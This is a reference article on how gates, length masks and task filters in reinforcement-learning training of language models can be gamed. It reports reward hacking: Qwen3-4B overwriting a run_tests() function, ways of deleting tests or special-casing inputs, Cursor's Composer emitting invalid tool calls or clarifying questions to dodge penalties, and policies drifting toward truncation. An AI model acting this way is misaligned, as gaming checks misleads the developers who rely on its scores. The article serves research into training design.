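# Gaming of Gates, Thresholds and Filters in Machine-Learning Training

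## What a gated training signal is

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring attempts more frequent. Developers of large language models use the method especially for mathematics and programming, where a checker can mark an answer right or wrong without a human reading it.

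Few of these training procedures use everything the model produces. Engineers drop attempts that run past a length limit, skip tasks that the model always solves, withhold a bonus until the model has succeeded at the main task, or throw out answers that look like cheating. Each of these rules is a gate, meaning that it determines whether an attempt, a task, a reward or an update may influence training. What passes through is the gated training signal. Engineers add gates mostly to save computing time or to keep bad examples out. But the model's own behaviour determines whether a gate's condition is met, so training can fit the model to the condition as readily as to the task.

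### From an attempt to an update

Suppose a language model is being trained to write programs. Each task consists of a short description of a function and a set of unit tests, which run the function on known inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it is a probability distribution over outputs. For a task x, it gives every possible program y a probability π(y | x). A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from that distribution. The reward is the rollout's score, here 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

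A policy-gradient method turns rewards into changes of the parameters. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the core of all such methods in one line, which in slightly simplified notation reads

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

where θ stands for the parameters. The gradient term, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make this particular program more likely. A is a single number for how good the program was. If A is positive, the parameters move in that direction and the model becomes more likely to write such a program again. If A is negative, they move the opposite way. If A is zero, the rollout adds nothing to the update.

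In the simplest version, A is the reward. This works, but the updates are noisy, and with rewards of 0 and 1 a failed program would contribute nothing to them. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the policy's average reward, and the difference is the advantage. Lambert explains that a baseline reduces the noise without changing the expected update, provided it does not depend on the particular attempt. Subtracting a baseline also changes the effect of a zero reward, because the update now lowers the probability of any rollout that scores below average.

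*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a now common version of the idea, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes its baseline from the policy's other attempts at the same task. It samples a group of rollouts per task, 64 in the original experiments, and gives rollout i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the coding model makes four attempts at one task and only the first passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. The passing program gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If two of the four had passed, each passing program would have got +1 and each failing one −1.

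If all four attempts had passed, or all four had failed, every reward would equal the mean and there would be no update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove the general rule for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of G attempts at a task are correct, the update for that task is the difference between the average gradient of the correct attempts and that of the incorrect ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(k(G − k))/G. With four attempts, the multiplier is 0.43 for one pass, 0.5 for two, and 0 for none or four.

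### Reward hacking

Unit tests are a proxy for what the developer wants, a program that does what the description asks. Reward hacking means getting high measured reward without doing what the designer meant the reward to measure. *Countdown-Code* (2026) defines this in a way that a computer can check, as a case where the proxy reward used in training is 1 while the true reward is 0.

The December 2025 post *Steering RL Training* describes a simple case in which researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on programming problems with a loophole in the scoring. The environment evaluated each answer by calling a function named run_tests(), and the model could define a function of the same name that replaced the real one. Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. It discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and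 after training it exploited it about 79% of the time on evaluation problems where the loophole was open. Some of its replacement functions returned without checking anything.

GRPO's formula does not guard against this. If the first of the four programs above had overwritten run_tests() and solved nothing, its reward would still be 1 and its advantage still +1.73. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists several other ways to get the same undeserved reward that are already familiar in software tasks: deleting or modifying the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status.

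*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a stricter, formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which reward hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy lowers the expected true reward. The looser definition, which applies to one attempt at a time, suits gates better because many gates act on single attempts. But in another 14% of cases, the trained model in *Steering RL Training* solved the problem correctly and also defined its own test function. Such an answer is not a hack under the looser definition, yet an update that rewards it reinforces overwriting the test function as well as solving the problem.

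### Where a gate can sit

A reward is a score for an attempt, and a gate determines whether that score affects the model's parameters. A hard gate is either fully open or fully closed, depending on a threshold, while a soft gate applies a weight that changes gradually around the threshold. Either kind can be placed at any of five points between the task and the finished model.

Gates are most commonly placed on attempts. Training runs cap the length of each rollout, at 1,536 tokens (word fragments) in the experiment with run_tests(), and a rollout that reaches the cap before giving an answer is called truncated. Finishing within the cap is then a gate. For training on human preferences, Lambert recommends scoring only the answers that the model ended by itself and penalizing those that ran too long. Another gate on attempts is not being flagged by a monitor, which is a classifier, probe or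 language-model judge used to detect suspected hacks.

A gate on tasks admits or excludes a problem together with all its attempts. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards every group of attempts that all received the same reward. By the arithmetic above, such a group provides no training signal, so discarding it only frees its place in the batch for a task that the model solves on some attempts but not others.

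Rewards often have several components, and a gate can apply to just one of them. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a coding model receives a reward of 3.0 for passing the unit tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. The smaller reward can have a large effect when no program passes. If four programs fail and only one compiles, the rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the compiling program an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct solution earned before. For compiling, this may be harmless or even useful, since a program has to compile before it can pass. For a bonus on short code it would be bad, because the shortest failing program would get the highest advantage in the group. A gate on that component gives the bonus only to programs that pass the tests.

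Some methods train by imitation and don't compare answers within a group. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *DeepSeekMath* compares with GRPO, the model generates answers, a gate checks them and keeps the correct ones, and the model trains to reproduce those. In the running example, the one program that passed becomes training text and the three that failed are discarded. Training gives every correct answer the same weight and doesn't directly penalize wrong ones.

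The coarsest gates act on whole updates or checkpoints (saved versions of the model). The trainer runs the new version on a separate set of programming tasks and returns to the previous version if the pass rate has fallen. A rejection discards the good rollouts along with the bad. GRPO already has a related but much finer gate, the clipping rule it takes from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization. When earlier steps on a batch have raised the probability of a well-scored output by more than a set margin, clipping removes any further push to raise it, as Lambert sets out case by case.

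### What a closed gate does to an attempt

A trainer can handle an attempt that a gate rejects in several ways. If the fourth attempt in the earlier group of four reaches the length limit before producing a program, the trainer can give it a reward of zero, set its advantage to zero (called masking), or impose a penalty, such as a reward of −1. If the trainer masks the attempt, it must also decide whether to include the attempt in the group's mean and standard deviation.

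| Treatment of the unfinished attempt | Advantage of the program that passed | Advantage of each of the two that failed | Advantage of the unfinished attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Masked, still counted in the group's statistics | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Masked, left out of the group's statistics | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Reward of −1 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |

A reward of zero treats an unfinished attempt the same as a wrong program. The attempt's advantage then depends on the other three rollouts. It is −0.58 in this group, but would be −1.73 if the other three had all passed and zero if they had all failed. Masking removes the attempt's direct contribution to the update in every case, so in this group an unfinished attempt is penalized less than a wrong program, and the policy can learn to use that difference. Unfinished attempts can still become more or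 less common under masking, because all outputs share the same parameters and the other three rollouts still update them.

The penalty pushes the unfinished attempt down more than twice as hard as a zero reward does. As a side effect, it lowers the group's mean from 0.25 to 0, which raises the two wrong programs from −0.58 to zero. Training on this group therefore no longer discourages the wrong programs.

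The effect of a penalty depends on the reward an answer has already earned. *Steering RL Training* compares a penalty on flagged answers with screening, which keeps them out of the update, and sets the penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. A hack that collects the full correctness reward and then loses the same amount nets zero for correctness, the same as an ordinary wrong program. An honest but wrong program that the monitor flags by mistake ends up below zero, because it has no correctness reward to offset the penalty.

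### Gaming and stagnation

A system games a gate when it learns to satisfy or avoid the gate's condition instead of learning the task. Overwriting run_tests(), for example, satisfies the condition. Avoidance helps when the gate spares an attempt a penalty, as when a policy that is about to fail keeps generating until it reaches the length limit and the trainer masks the result. This avoidance is gaming but not reward hacking in the usual sense, because the attempt only escapes a low reward and doesn't earn a high one.

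Stagnation happens when training stops improving the model because too little usable signal passes the gate. GRPO is prone to it even without a further rule, because a group of attempts produces no update if they all succeed or all fail. If the policy solves a task with probability p, this happens to a group of G attempts with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With four attempts, that is 12.5% for a task the policy solves half the time and 81% for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. The share would differ for another model or set of problems, but it is large enough to show that training may have little signal to spare.

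An inaccurate gate further reduces the remaining training signal. On the task with a 5% success rate, a group of four contains at least one passing program 18.5% of the time. If a gate wrongly masks half of all passing programs, the chance that a group contains a usable pass drops to 9.6%, and the trainer needs roughly twice as many groups to find one.

Each hack also has a larger effect on training when honest passes are rare. In about four out of five groups on that task, every honest attempt fails, so there is nothing to reinforce. If one of the four attempts overwrites the tests, it alone gets a positive advantage, and the whole update for that task moves the policy towards overwriting tests.

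## Deciding what an unfinished attempt should cost

A length limit keeps a training run from using computing time on attempts that never end, but it also produces attempts that a checker can't grade. A model may be most of the way through a sound argument when it reaches the limit, or it may have repeated one sentence for thousands of tokens, and either way it leaves no final answer. Longer programming tasks can also end without a result because the model runs out of permitted steps, a command exceeds its time limit, or the machine running the code crashes. The trainer has to assign some value to all of these unfinished attempts.

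Giving an unfinished attempt a reward of zero is the simplest choice, but if another attempt in the group succeeds, the update makes everything in the unfinished one less likely, including any sound reasoning. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a false label, because coherent reasoning that stops just short of its answer is treated as a wrong answer.

DAPO instead masks these attempts, a technique called overlong filtering. It also has a milder option, a penalty that grows gradually with length. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the case for masking: under DAPO's 16,000-token limit, penalising a well-reasoned answer merely for its length could give the model a misleading training signal, and masking made training steadier and improved the results. Later experiments have only partly supported this, and one found that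 a policy's answers grew towards the limit once its trainers stopped counting the attempts that hit it.

### How a mask can favour not finishing

A small model shows where such a drift comes from. The calculations under this heading are this reference's own.

Suppose an attempt at some task can end in only three ways: correct with probability 0.2, wrong with probability 0.4, and truncated with probability 0.4. The policy is a softmax, which means that each outcome k has an adjustable number z_k (its logit) and a probability p_k proportional to e^(z_k). A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The advantage A_k omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Averaged over many attempts, a policy-gradient step of unit size changes the logits by

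Δz_k = p_k (A_k − Σ_j p_j A_j)

and, to a first approximation, changes the probabilities by

Δp_k = p_k (Δz_k − Σ_j p_j Δz_j)

If the trainer scores truncated attempts as zero, the group's average is 0.2 and the advantages are +0.8 for correct, −0.2 for wrong and −0.2 for truncated. The probability-weighted average of the advantages is zero, so the logits change by +0.16, −0.08 and −0.08. The weighted average of those changes is −0.032, so the truncated share changes by 0.4 × (−0.08 + 0.032) = −0.019, and truncation becomes rarer, as the trainer would want.

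If the trainer masks truncated attempts and leaves them out of the average, the average among finished attempts is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33, so a correct answer gets +0.67, a wrong one −0.33 and a truncated one 0. The logits change by +0.133, −0.133 and 0, with a weighted average of −0.027, and the truncated share rises by 0.4 × 0.027 = 0.011. It rises even though the truncation logit doesn't change, because wrong answers lose 0.043 of probability and correct answers gain only 0.032.

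Keeping masked attempts in the average gives a result in between. The average is again 0.2, so the advantages are +0.8, −0.2 and 0. Finished attempts now get a net upward push relative to truncated ones, which almost exactly cancels the drift and leaves a change of −0.001.

That near-balance depends on the task's difficulty. The table shows how the truncated share changes for the same task, a harder one and an easier one.

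| Shares of correct, wrong and truncated | Scored zero | Masked, kept in the average | Masked, left out of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | −0.019 | −0.001 | +0.011 |
| 0.05, 0.55, 0.40 (harder) | 0.000 | +0.006 | +0.009 |
| 0.45, 0.15, 0.40 (easier) | −0.084 | −0.042 | −0.014 |

When the trainer leaves masked attempts out of the average, the change has a simple form:

Δp_truncated = p_truncated × [p_correct × p_wrong / (p_correct + p_wrong)] × (p_wrong − p_correct)

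The first two factors are positive, so truncation becomes more common whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the size of these numbers but not their signs.

The same incentive applies within a single attempt. If an attempt has a chance q of being correct if finished, and its group's average is b, finishing gives an expected advantage of q(1 − b) − (1 − q)b = q − b. Running into the limit gives zero under a mask, so it is better than finishing whenever q is below b. In the example, that threshold is 33% if the trainer leaves truncated attempts out of the average and 20% if it keeps them in. If truncated attempts instead score zero, running into the limit gives −b, and finishing is never worse. The policy need not calculate any of this for truncation to become a way to avoid negative reward, because training makes text that tends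 to lead to wrong answers less likely and leaves alone text that tends to run out of room.

A penalty of −1 removes the incentive to leave an attempt unfinished, but it also weakens the pressure against wrong answers, as in the earlier group of four. In the three-outcome example, the penalty lowers the truncated share by 0.109 per unit step, and nearly half of that probability (0.051) goes to wrong answers.

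### What Skywork-OR1 found at 8,000 tokens

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct test of these choices. The team was training Skywork-OR1, a family of models that reason at length before answering. To save computing time, they started with a limit of roughly 8,000 tokens and raised it in later stages. At the start of the first stage, about 40% of attempts were truncated and received a reward of zero.

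Training accuracy rose from the beginning, but for a reason that had little to do with better mathematics. During the first 100 steps the accuracy of finished attempts dropped sharply, while truncation dropped even faster. He and colleagues explain this by splitting the expected reward on each problem into two factors:

accuracy = P(finished) × accuracy given finished

The policy can raise accuracy by finishing more attempts or by getting more of the finished ones right. If the share of attempts that finish rises from 60% to 90% while the share of those that are correct falls from 50% to 45%, accuracy still rises from 30% to 40.5%. In the Skywork-OR1 run, the policy first learned to finish, and the accuracy of finished attempts began to improve slightly only after about step 100.

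He and colleagues wanted training to concentrate on the quality of the answers, so they compared three treatments of truncated attempts, starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with groups of 16:

- no mask, so that a truncated attempt scores zero
- a mask that also leaves truncated attempts out of the group's mean and standard deviation, which they call Adv-Mask-Before
- a mask that keeps truncated attempts in those statistics, which they call Adv-Mask-After

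Their formula for accuracy can be used to work out what each treatment encourages, though this derivation isn't in their report. If P is the probability of finishing and a is the accuracy of finished attempts, then scoring truncated attempts as zero gives an expected update on one problem of P∇a + a∇P, which encourages both better answers and more finishing. Adv-Mask-Before subtracts the average of finished attempts alone, so its expected update (before any division by the standard deviation) is just P∇a, which doesn't favour finishing. Adv-Mask-After gives P∇a + (1 − P)a∇P. With 40% of attempts truncated, it keeps 40% of the original push towards finishing, and it keeps less as truncation becomes rarer.

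The results followed the order this predicts. Under Adv-Mask-Before, the accuracy of finished attempts kept rising, but so did the share of truncated attempts, and overall training accuracy fell. With no mask or with Adv-Mask-After, overall accuracy rose while the accuracy of finished attempts dropped sharply in the early steps. Adv-Mask-After's effect on length was also intermediate.

He and colleagues write that the outcome of Adv-Mask-Before appears to be "a form of reward hacking". For a single attempt this is only avoidance, but their description fits the policy as a whole. The mask had in effect replaced overall accuracy with accuracy on finished attempts, and training raised this substitute while lowering overall accuracy.

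The three-outcome model doesn't explain all the results. It predicts more truncation under Adv-Mask-Before, but also a slightly higher share of correct answers, and the actual share fell. This is probably because a real model's outcomes aren't separate options. An update that reinforces long, careful reasoning because it is often right when it finishes will also lengthen other attempts, some of which would have been correct within 8K tokens.

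He and colleagues tested all three models at different token limits to see whether the masks had taught better reasoning that the short limit was hiding. They used the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and averaged over 32 attempts. At 32K tokens, where answers rarely reach the limit, the three models had the same accuracy. For Adv-Mask-Before, the researchers suggest that the growing share of masked attempts left fewer usable ones in each batch, which would be a mild case of stagnation.

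Training without a mask did have the benefit of shorter answers. In the related model Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, the 8K stage cut the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 while accuracy at 32K stayed comparable. When the limit later rose to 16K, answers grew longer again and accuracy improved. He et al. therefore used no mask in their final recipe. They compared masks on only one 7-billion-parameter starting model at one training limit, so the comparison can't show what a mask does at longer limits.

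### Where masking helped

The AceReason experiments cover a wider range of limits. Liu, Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages, with limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. In each stage they compared masking truncated attempts with giving them a negative reward. About 30% of attempts initially ran over the limit in the 8K stage, and masking clearly improved scores on AIME problems tested with a 32K limit. The improvement was smaller in the 16K stage and nearly gone in the 24K stage. In the 32K stage, the model trained without masking did better.

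The table shows percentage accuracy after the 32K stage. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems, and neither model had yet undergone reinforcement learning on code.

| Benchmark | With mask, tested at 32K | Without mask, tested at 32K | With mask, tested at 64K | Without mask, tested at 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
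| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The unmasked model is ahead in all eight comparisons, but most of the gaps are small. Liu, Yang and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at about 0.7 points with 64 attempts per problem, so a gap of 1.2 points between two scores isn't far outside sampling noise. The gap of about three points on LiveCodeBench v6 is more convincing. They attribute the unmasked model's advantage to more concise answers, which fit within 32K tokens more often. The masked model was still slightly behind when the limit was doubled to 64K, which counts against a claim they cite from the developers of DeepCoder, an open coding model, that masking helps a model use longer limits at test time.

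*Tricks or Traps?* reports similar results for two other models, Qwen3-8B and the corresponding base model, which hadn't been through instruction training. The training runs used limits of 8K, 16K and 20K tokens. Masking helped substantially at 8K and much less at 20K. In attempts that hit the 20K limit, the model was more often repeating itself or failing to stop, so the mask mainly removed attempts that deserved a low reward anyway. At 20K, the policy trained with masking also wrote longer answers than the one trained without it.

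Two of its findings suggest that a mask doesn't always create a refuge. At 8K, the mask was associated with shorter answers, whereas Adv-Mask-Before had produced more truncation. And when the instruction-trained model learned without a mask, repetitive, never-ending text made up a growing share of its overlong attempts, while with the mask that share fell and stayed low. This may be because a truncated attempt contains no end marker. Penalising it makes its tokens less likely but doesn't directly teach the model where to stop, and it may disrupt what the model had already learned about stopping.

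The distinction between an attempt that needs more room and one that is going in circles suggests a more selective mask. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, published one in March 2026 as part of MicroCoder-GRPO, a training method for coding models. Their conditional truncation mask sets an attempt's advantage to zero only if all of these conditions hold:

- the attempt has reached the maximum length
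- it hasn't given an incorrect answer, so it is either correct or incomplete
- its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, which is the test for repetition
- a random draw selects it, with a probability ρ that the trainer sets

Every other truncated attempt keeps its ordinary advantage. In the published formula, masked attempts still count towards the group's average, which preserves some of the pressure to finish. Li and colleagues report that performance rose faster to a first peak with more masking, but improved for longer and peaked higher with less. Masking every truncated attempt led to a rapid decline after the peak. Training with the conditional mask was more stable than with complete masking or none, and ended with higher performance.

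When the trainer masks only a random share of truncated attempts, running past the length limit no longer reliably avoids the penalty. Yet Li and colleagues found that answers grew about as fast with 30% masking as with complete masking. By the calculation used for Skywork-OR1, growth should be considerably slower with 30% masking. If 40% of attempts are truncated, the update keeps 82% of the pull towards finishing, compared with 40% when the trainer masks them all. The calculation therefore misses something about how length spreads through a policy.

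The repetition test is also narrow. As Li and colleagues describe it, the test detects a loop only if the text repeats exactly every 128 tokens, which happens when the length of the loop divides 128. A model that repeated a 100-token paragraph until it reached the limit would pass as non-repetitive and could receive the mask. They don't report this happening, but a model could learn to exploit this gap during training.

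The mask's contribution to final accuracy is less clear. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained at 4K tokens and tested at 8K, the full method solved 24.0% of LiveCodeBench problems, against 20.4% for a version of DAPO and 19.3% for GRPO. But the full method also uses a new rule to choose its sampling temperature (how random the model's outputs are), so the difference can't be attributed to the mask alone.

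### Why the experiments disagree

The length of the limit explains much of the pattern. Many attempts cut off at 8K tokens are on their way to a correct answer, while a larger share of those cut off at 20K or more are stuck in loops that would never produce one.

As a rough threshold, a mask treats truncated attempts more accurately than a score of zero does when s, the share of them that would turn out correct with enough room, is more than half the accuracy of finished attempts. (This is also this reference's own calculation.) In the three-outcome example, the group's average with no limit would be 0.2 + 0.4s, so a truncated attempt should get an average advantage of s − (0.2 + 0.4s) = 0.6s − 0.2. A score of zero gives it −0.2, which is too low by 0.6s, while a mask gives it 0. The two errors are equal at s = 1/6, which is half the accuracy of finished attempts in this example, and the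 mask is closer above that point. The factor of one half holds for any shares of the three outcomes. A trainer can estimate s before choosing by letting a sample of truncated attempts run past the limit.

A mask that is more accurate on average still gives hopeless and promising unfinished attempts the same zero weight, so a hopeless attempt can still avoid a penalty by not finishing. The trainer has to weigh the unfairness of penalizing promising attempts against the risk that the model will later drift toward leaving attempts unfinished.

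The right penalty also depends on the token limit users will face. If a developer trains at 8K tokens to save money but will let the finished model use 32K, running past 8K isn't a real failure, and there is a good argument for not penalising it. When training and testing both stop at 32K, a truncated answer is as useless to the user as a wrong one. Masking it then removes a correct penalty, which fits the reversal in the last AceReason stage.

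None of this explains why a mask helped in the AceReason experiments at an 8K limit but not in Skywork-OR1's at the same limit, when both teams tested at 32K. The amount of truncation can't be the reason, because Skywork-OR1 began with more of it, about 40% against 30%, and so should have had more unfair penalties to remove.

Problem difficulty is a more likely explanation. Liu, Yang and colleagues filled their 8K stage with relatively simple questions, most of which DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, answered in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. The Skywork-OR1 mixture included additional hard problems and excluded problems that the starting model always solved. According to the three-outcome model, truncation under Adv-Mask-Before spreads when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and shrinks otherwise. In what appears to be the masked run, the average answer in the AceReason 8K stage fell from over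 5,000 tokens to about 4,000. This explanation remains a guess because none of these experiments varied difficulty and masking together.

The teams may also have compared masking with different baselines. He and colleagues gave truncated attempts a reward of zero, the same as wrong answers. Liu, Yang and colleagues describe their alternative to masking as a negative reward. If they meant a reward below that of a wrong answer, they penalized truncation more heavily in their unmasked run than He and colleagues did, which would make masking look better by comparison.

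The measured benefit of a mask could also depend on when the trainer stops. In the AceReason 8K stage, accuracy on AIME 2025 first fell from 48.4% to 44.6% and then partly recovered. Models that scored higher at the end of that stage didn't score higher after the next one. Those trained for 1,200, 1,600 and 2,300 steps at 8K scored 44.6%, 46.5% and 46.8%, but after the 16K stage they scored 56.7%, 56.7% and 54.8%. In the comparison of masks, every later stage started from the model trained with the mask, so the experiment doesn't show whether a run that penalised truncation from the beginning would have ended with lower accuracy.

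There is some evidence that penalizing length early in training can do lasting damage. Li et al. found that training with a small maximum length made a coding model's answers shorter and less varied, and that after enough of this training, the model hardly recovered when they raised the limit. He et al. saw answers lengthen again as soon as they raised the limit from 8K to 16K. The two results come from different models and tasks. Li et al. also found that the effect was worse with tighter limits and longer training, so a short first stage may be safe even if a long one isn't.

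### Timeouts, crashes and broken tool calls

An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a file editor or a command line and reading their output. Its attempts can fail to finish for reasons other than length. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a software engineering agent trained from the open model Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 programming tasks. Its training used compact filtering, an extension of DAPO's mask that covers any attempt that fills its context (the maximum amount of text the model can process), reaches the maximum number of steps, or runs for more than 20 minutes.

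They added the mask mainly to prevent undeserved reward. An agent can fix a bug in its first ten steps without realising it, then edit unrelated files until time runs out. If the tests still pass, the attempt earns a reward of 1, and the update reinforces the pointless edits as well as the fix. With the mask, the agent has to submit its work deliberately to earn any reward. Together AI reports that undeserved rewards accumulated until training collapsed, and that compact filtering prevented or delayed the collapse in a comparison using the smaller Qwen3-14B.

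The mask affects promising and hopeless attempts differently. An agent that already has a working fix loses its reward if it doesn't submit, so the mask pushes it to finish. An agent that is getting nowhere can avoid a negative advantage by continuing until the time or steps run out. During training with compact filtering, the average number of steps rose while the text per step became shorter, which Together AI takes as a sign that the agent was reasoning across steps instead of overthinking each one. The average would also rise if attempts drifted towards the step limit. Plotting the share of masked attempts over the run would help distinguish these explanations.

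DeepSWE didn't mask every timeout. If an agent's submitted program takes more than five minutes to pass the tests, it scores zero. It makes sense to penalize these timeouts, because slow code is a fault in the answer. An attempt may also time out because the environment is slow, which the agent has less control over. In DeepSWE's training, each step started 512 containers (isolated environments for running code) at once, and the load eventually crashed the software that managed them.

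Masking does no harm when the model can't influence the failure. If a machine crashes with the same probability whatever the model writes, the probability of finishing is constant and ∇P is zero. This leaves only P∇a in the formulas above, so masking the crashed attempts and scoring them as zero give the same update on average, though scoring them as zero adds noise. It is hard to know that crashes are independent of the model, since a program that uses too much memory can also bring down a machine.

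Epoch AI, a research institute, describes a scoring rule that separates failures by cause for the DeepSWE benchmark, which is distinct from the agent of the same name. A run that exceeds the context or times out counts as a failure, while errors by the model's provider or in the infrastructure don't count. Sorting these causes incorrectly makes one score wrong in a benchmark, but in training the model can learn to produce whichever failure the rule excuses.

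This happened with Composer, a coding model made by the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues that AI Beat discussed in March 2026, describes training the model on its interactions with real users and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and the trainers originally discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by including invalid calls in training as negative examples.

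Discarding malformed calls presumably seemed harmless because they look like technical faults. They are also much easier to produce than truncated answers, since a model can make one at any step with only a few tokens. The post doesn't report how often the behaviour occurred or how much the fix reduced it, and the account comes from the company itself. Even so, it is direct evidence that a model learned to trigger an exclusion, and did so selectively on tasks it would otherwise fail, as the comparison between q and b predicts.

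Composer also learned to avoid penalties in a way that involved no discarded data. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it would ask the user a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. A clarifying question is often the right response to an unclear request, so the trainers couldn't treat every one as a failure. But nothing in the reward ever made asking less favorable than editing, and without intervention the rate of edits would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

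## Choosing which tasks are allowed to train the model

Rules about unfinished attempts take effect only after the model has used computing time on a task. A trainer can also select tasks beforehand, usually by how often the model solves them. Under GRPO, a task that the model always or never solves adds nothing to training, so most of these gates favour the tasks in between. But a middling pass rate can come from guessing, a badly worded question or occasional cheating as well as from partial skill, and the trainer can't tell which from the rate alone.

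### The chance that a group is mixed

If the model solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that a group of G is mixed, with at least one pass and one failure, is

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each of 16 attempts passes with probability p = 0.01, the chance that all fail is 0.99^16 = 0.851 and the chance that all pass is negligible, so about 15% of groups are mixed. At p = 0.2, the chance that all fail drops to 0.8^16 = 0.028, so about 97% of groups are mixed.

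| Pass rate p | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 0.2 | 83.2% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula is symmetric, so a task that the model solves 99% of the time gives a mixed group as rarely as one it solves 1% of the time. Larger groups are mixed more often, but they don't reduce the number of attempts needed per mixed group. At p = 0.01 the trainer needs about 104 attempts per mixed group with groups of 8, 108 with groups of 16 and 135 with groups of 64.

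### Dynamic sampling

DAPO's answer is to keep sampling until every group in the batch is mixed. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, call this dynamic sampling. In their mathematics experiments it works as follows:

1. Draw 512 problems and sample 16 answers to each.
2. Mark every answer as correct or incorrect.
3. Discard any problem with 0 or 16 correct answers and put the rest in a buffer.
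4. If the buffer is still too small for a full batch, draw more problems and repeat.
5. When the buffer is full, compute the advantages and update the model.

The third step counts correct answers and ignores the rest of the reward, so it would discard the earlier group of four failed programs in which only one earned the bonus for compiling.

Yu and colleagues introduced the filter because the share of problems the model always solved kept growing during training, which made the updates noisier. Adding dynamic sampling raised the AIME 2024 score of a model trained from Qwen2.5-32B from 42% to 50%, the largest gain in a series of changes that started from plain GRPO at 30%. Because it was the last change, the 8-point gain measures its effect on top of the others, and it might add less by itself.

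The number of extra attempts depends on how many groups the trainer discards. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math are uniform, and at that rate a full batch takes about 1.8 times as many attempts. At 80%, it takes five times as many. Yu and colleagues report that total training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer updates and a few very long answers usually determine how long generation takes. The second reason holds best when the trainer requests the extra attempts in the same round, since each further round has its own long answers to wait for.

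*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight answers required more computation and raised the training objective, but did not improve accuracy. The filter the paper describes can remove a problem's correct answers and keep the wrong ones. DAPO's rule keeps or discards the whole group, so the result may not apply to it.

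*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises a different objection, that with a fixed group size most groups from hard tasks are discarded, which biases training towards tasks of medium difficulty. By the table, a task with p = 0.2 enters the batch 6.5 times as often as one with p = 0.01. Plain GRPO has the same bias, though. Reinforce-Ada therefore varies the number of attempts per task, so that a hard task can get enough to include a pass. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's filter but increases the advantage of rare correct answers on hard tasks, a change of fewer than 30 lines of code.

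### When the only pass is a cheat

Both of these methods treat a rare pass as a real solution. Before training, Qwen3-4B exploited the run_tests() loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. If all of those answers had earned the reward, about one pass in 220 would be a cheat on a task the model honestly solves one time in five, and about one in twelve on a task it solves one time in a hundred. On a task it can't solve, every pass would be a cheat, so a filter that admits only mixed groups would admit that task exactly when the model had cheated.

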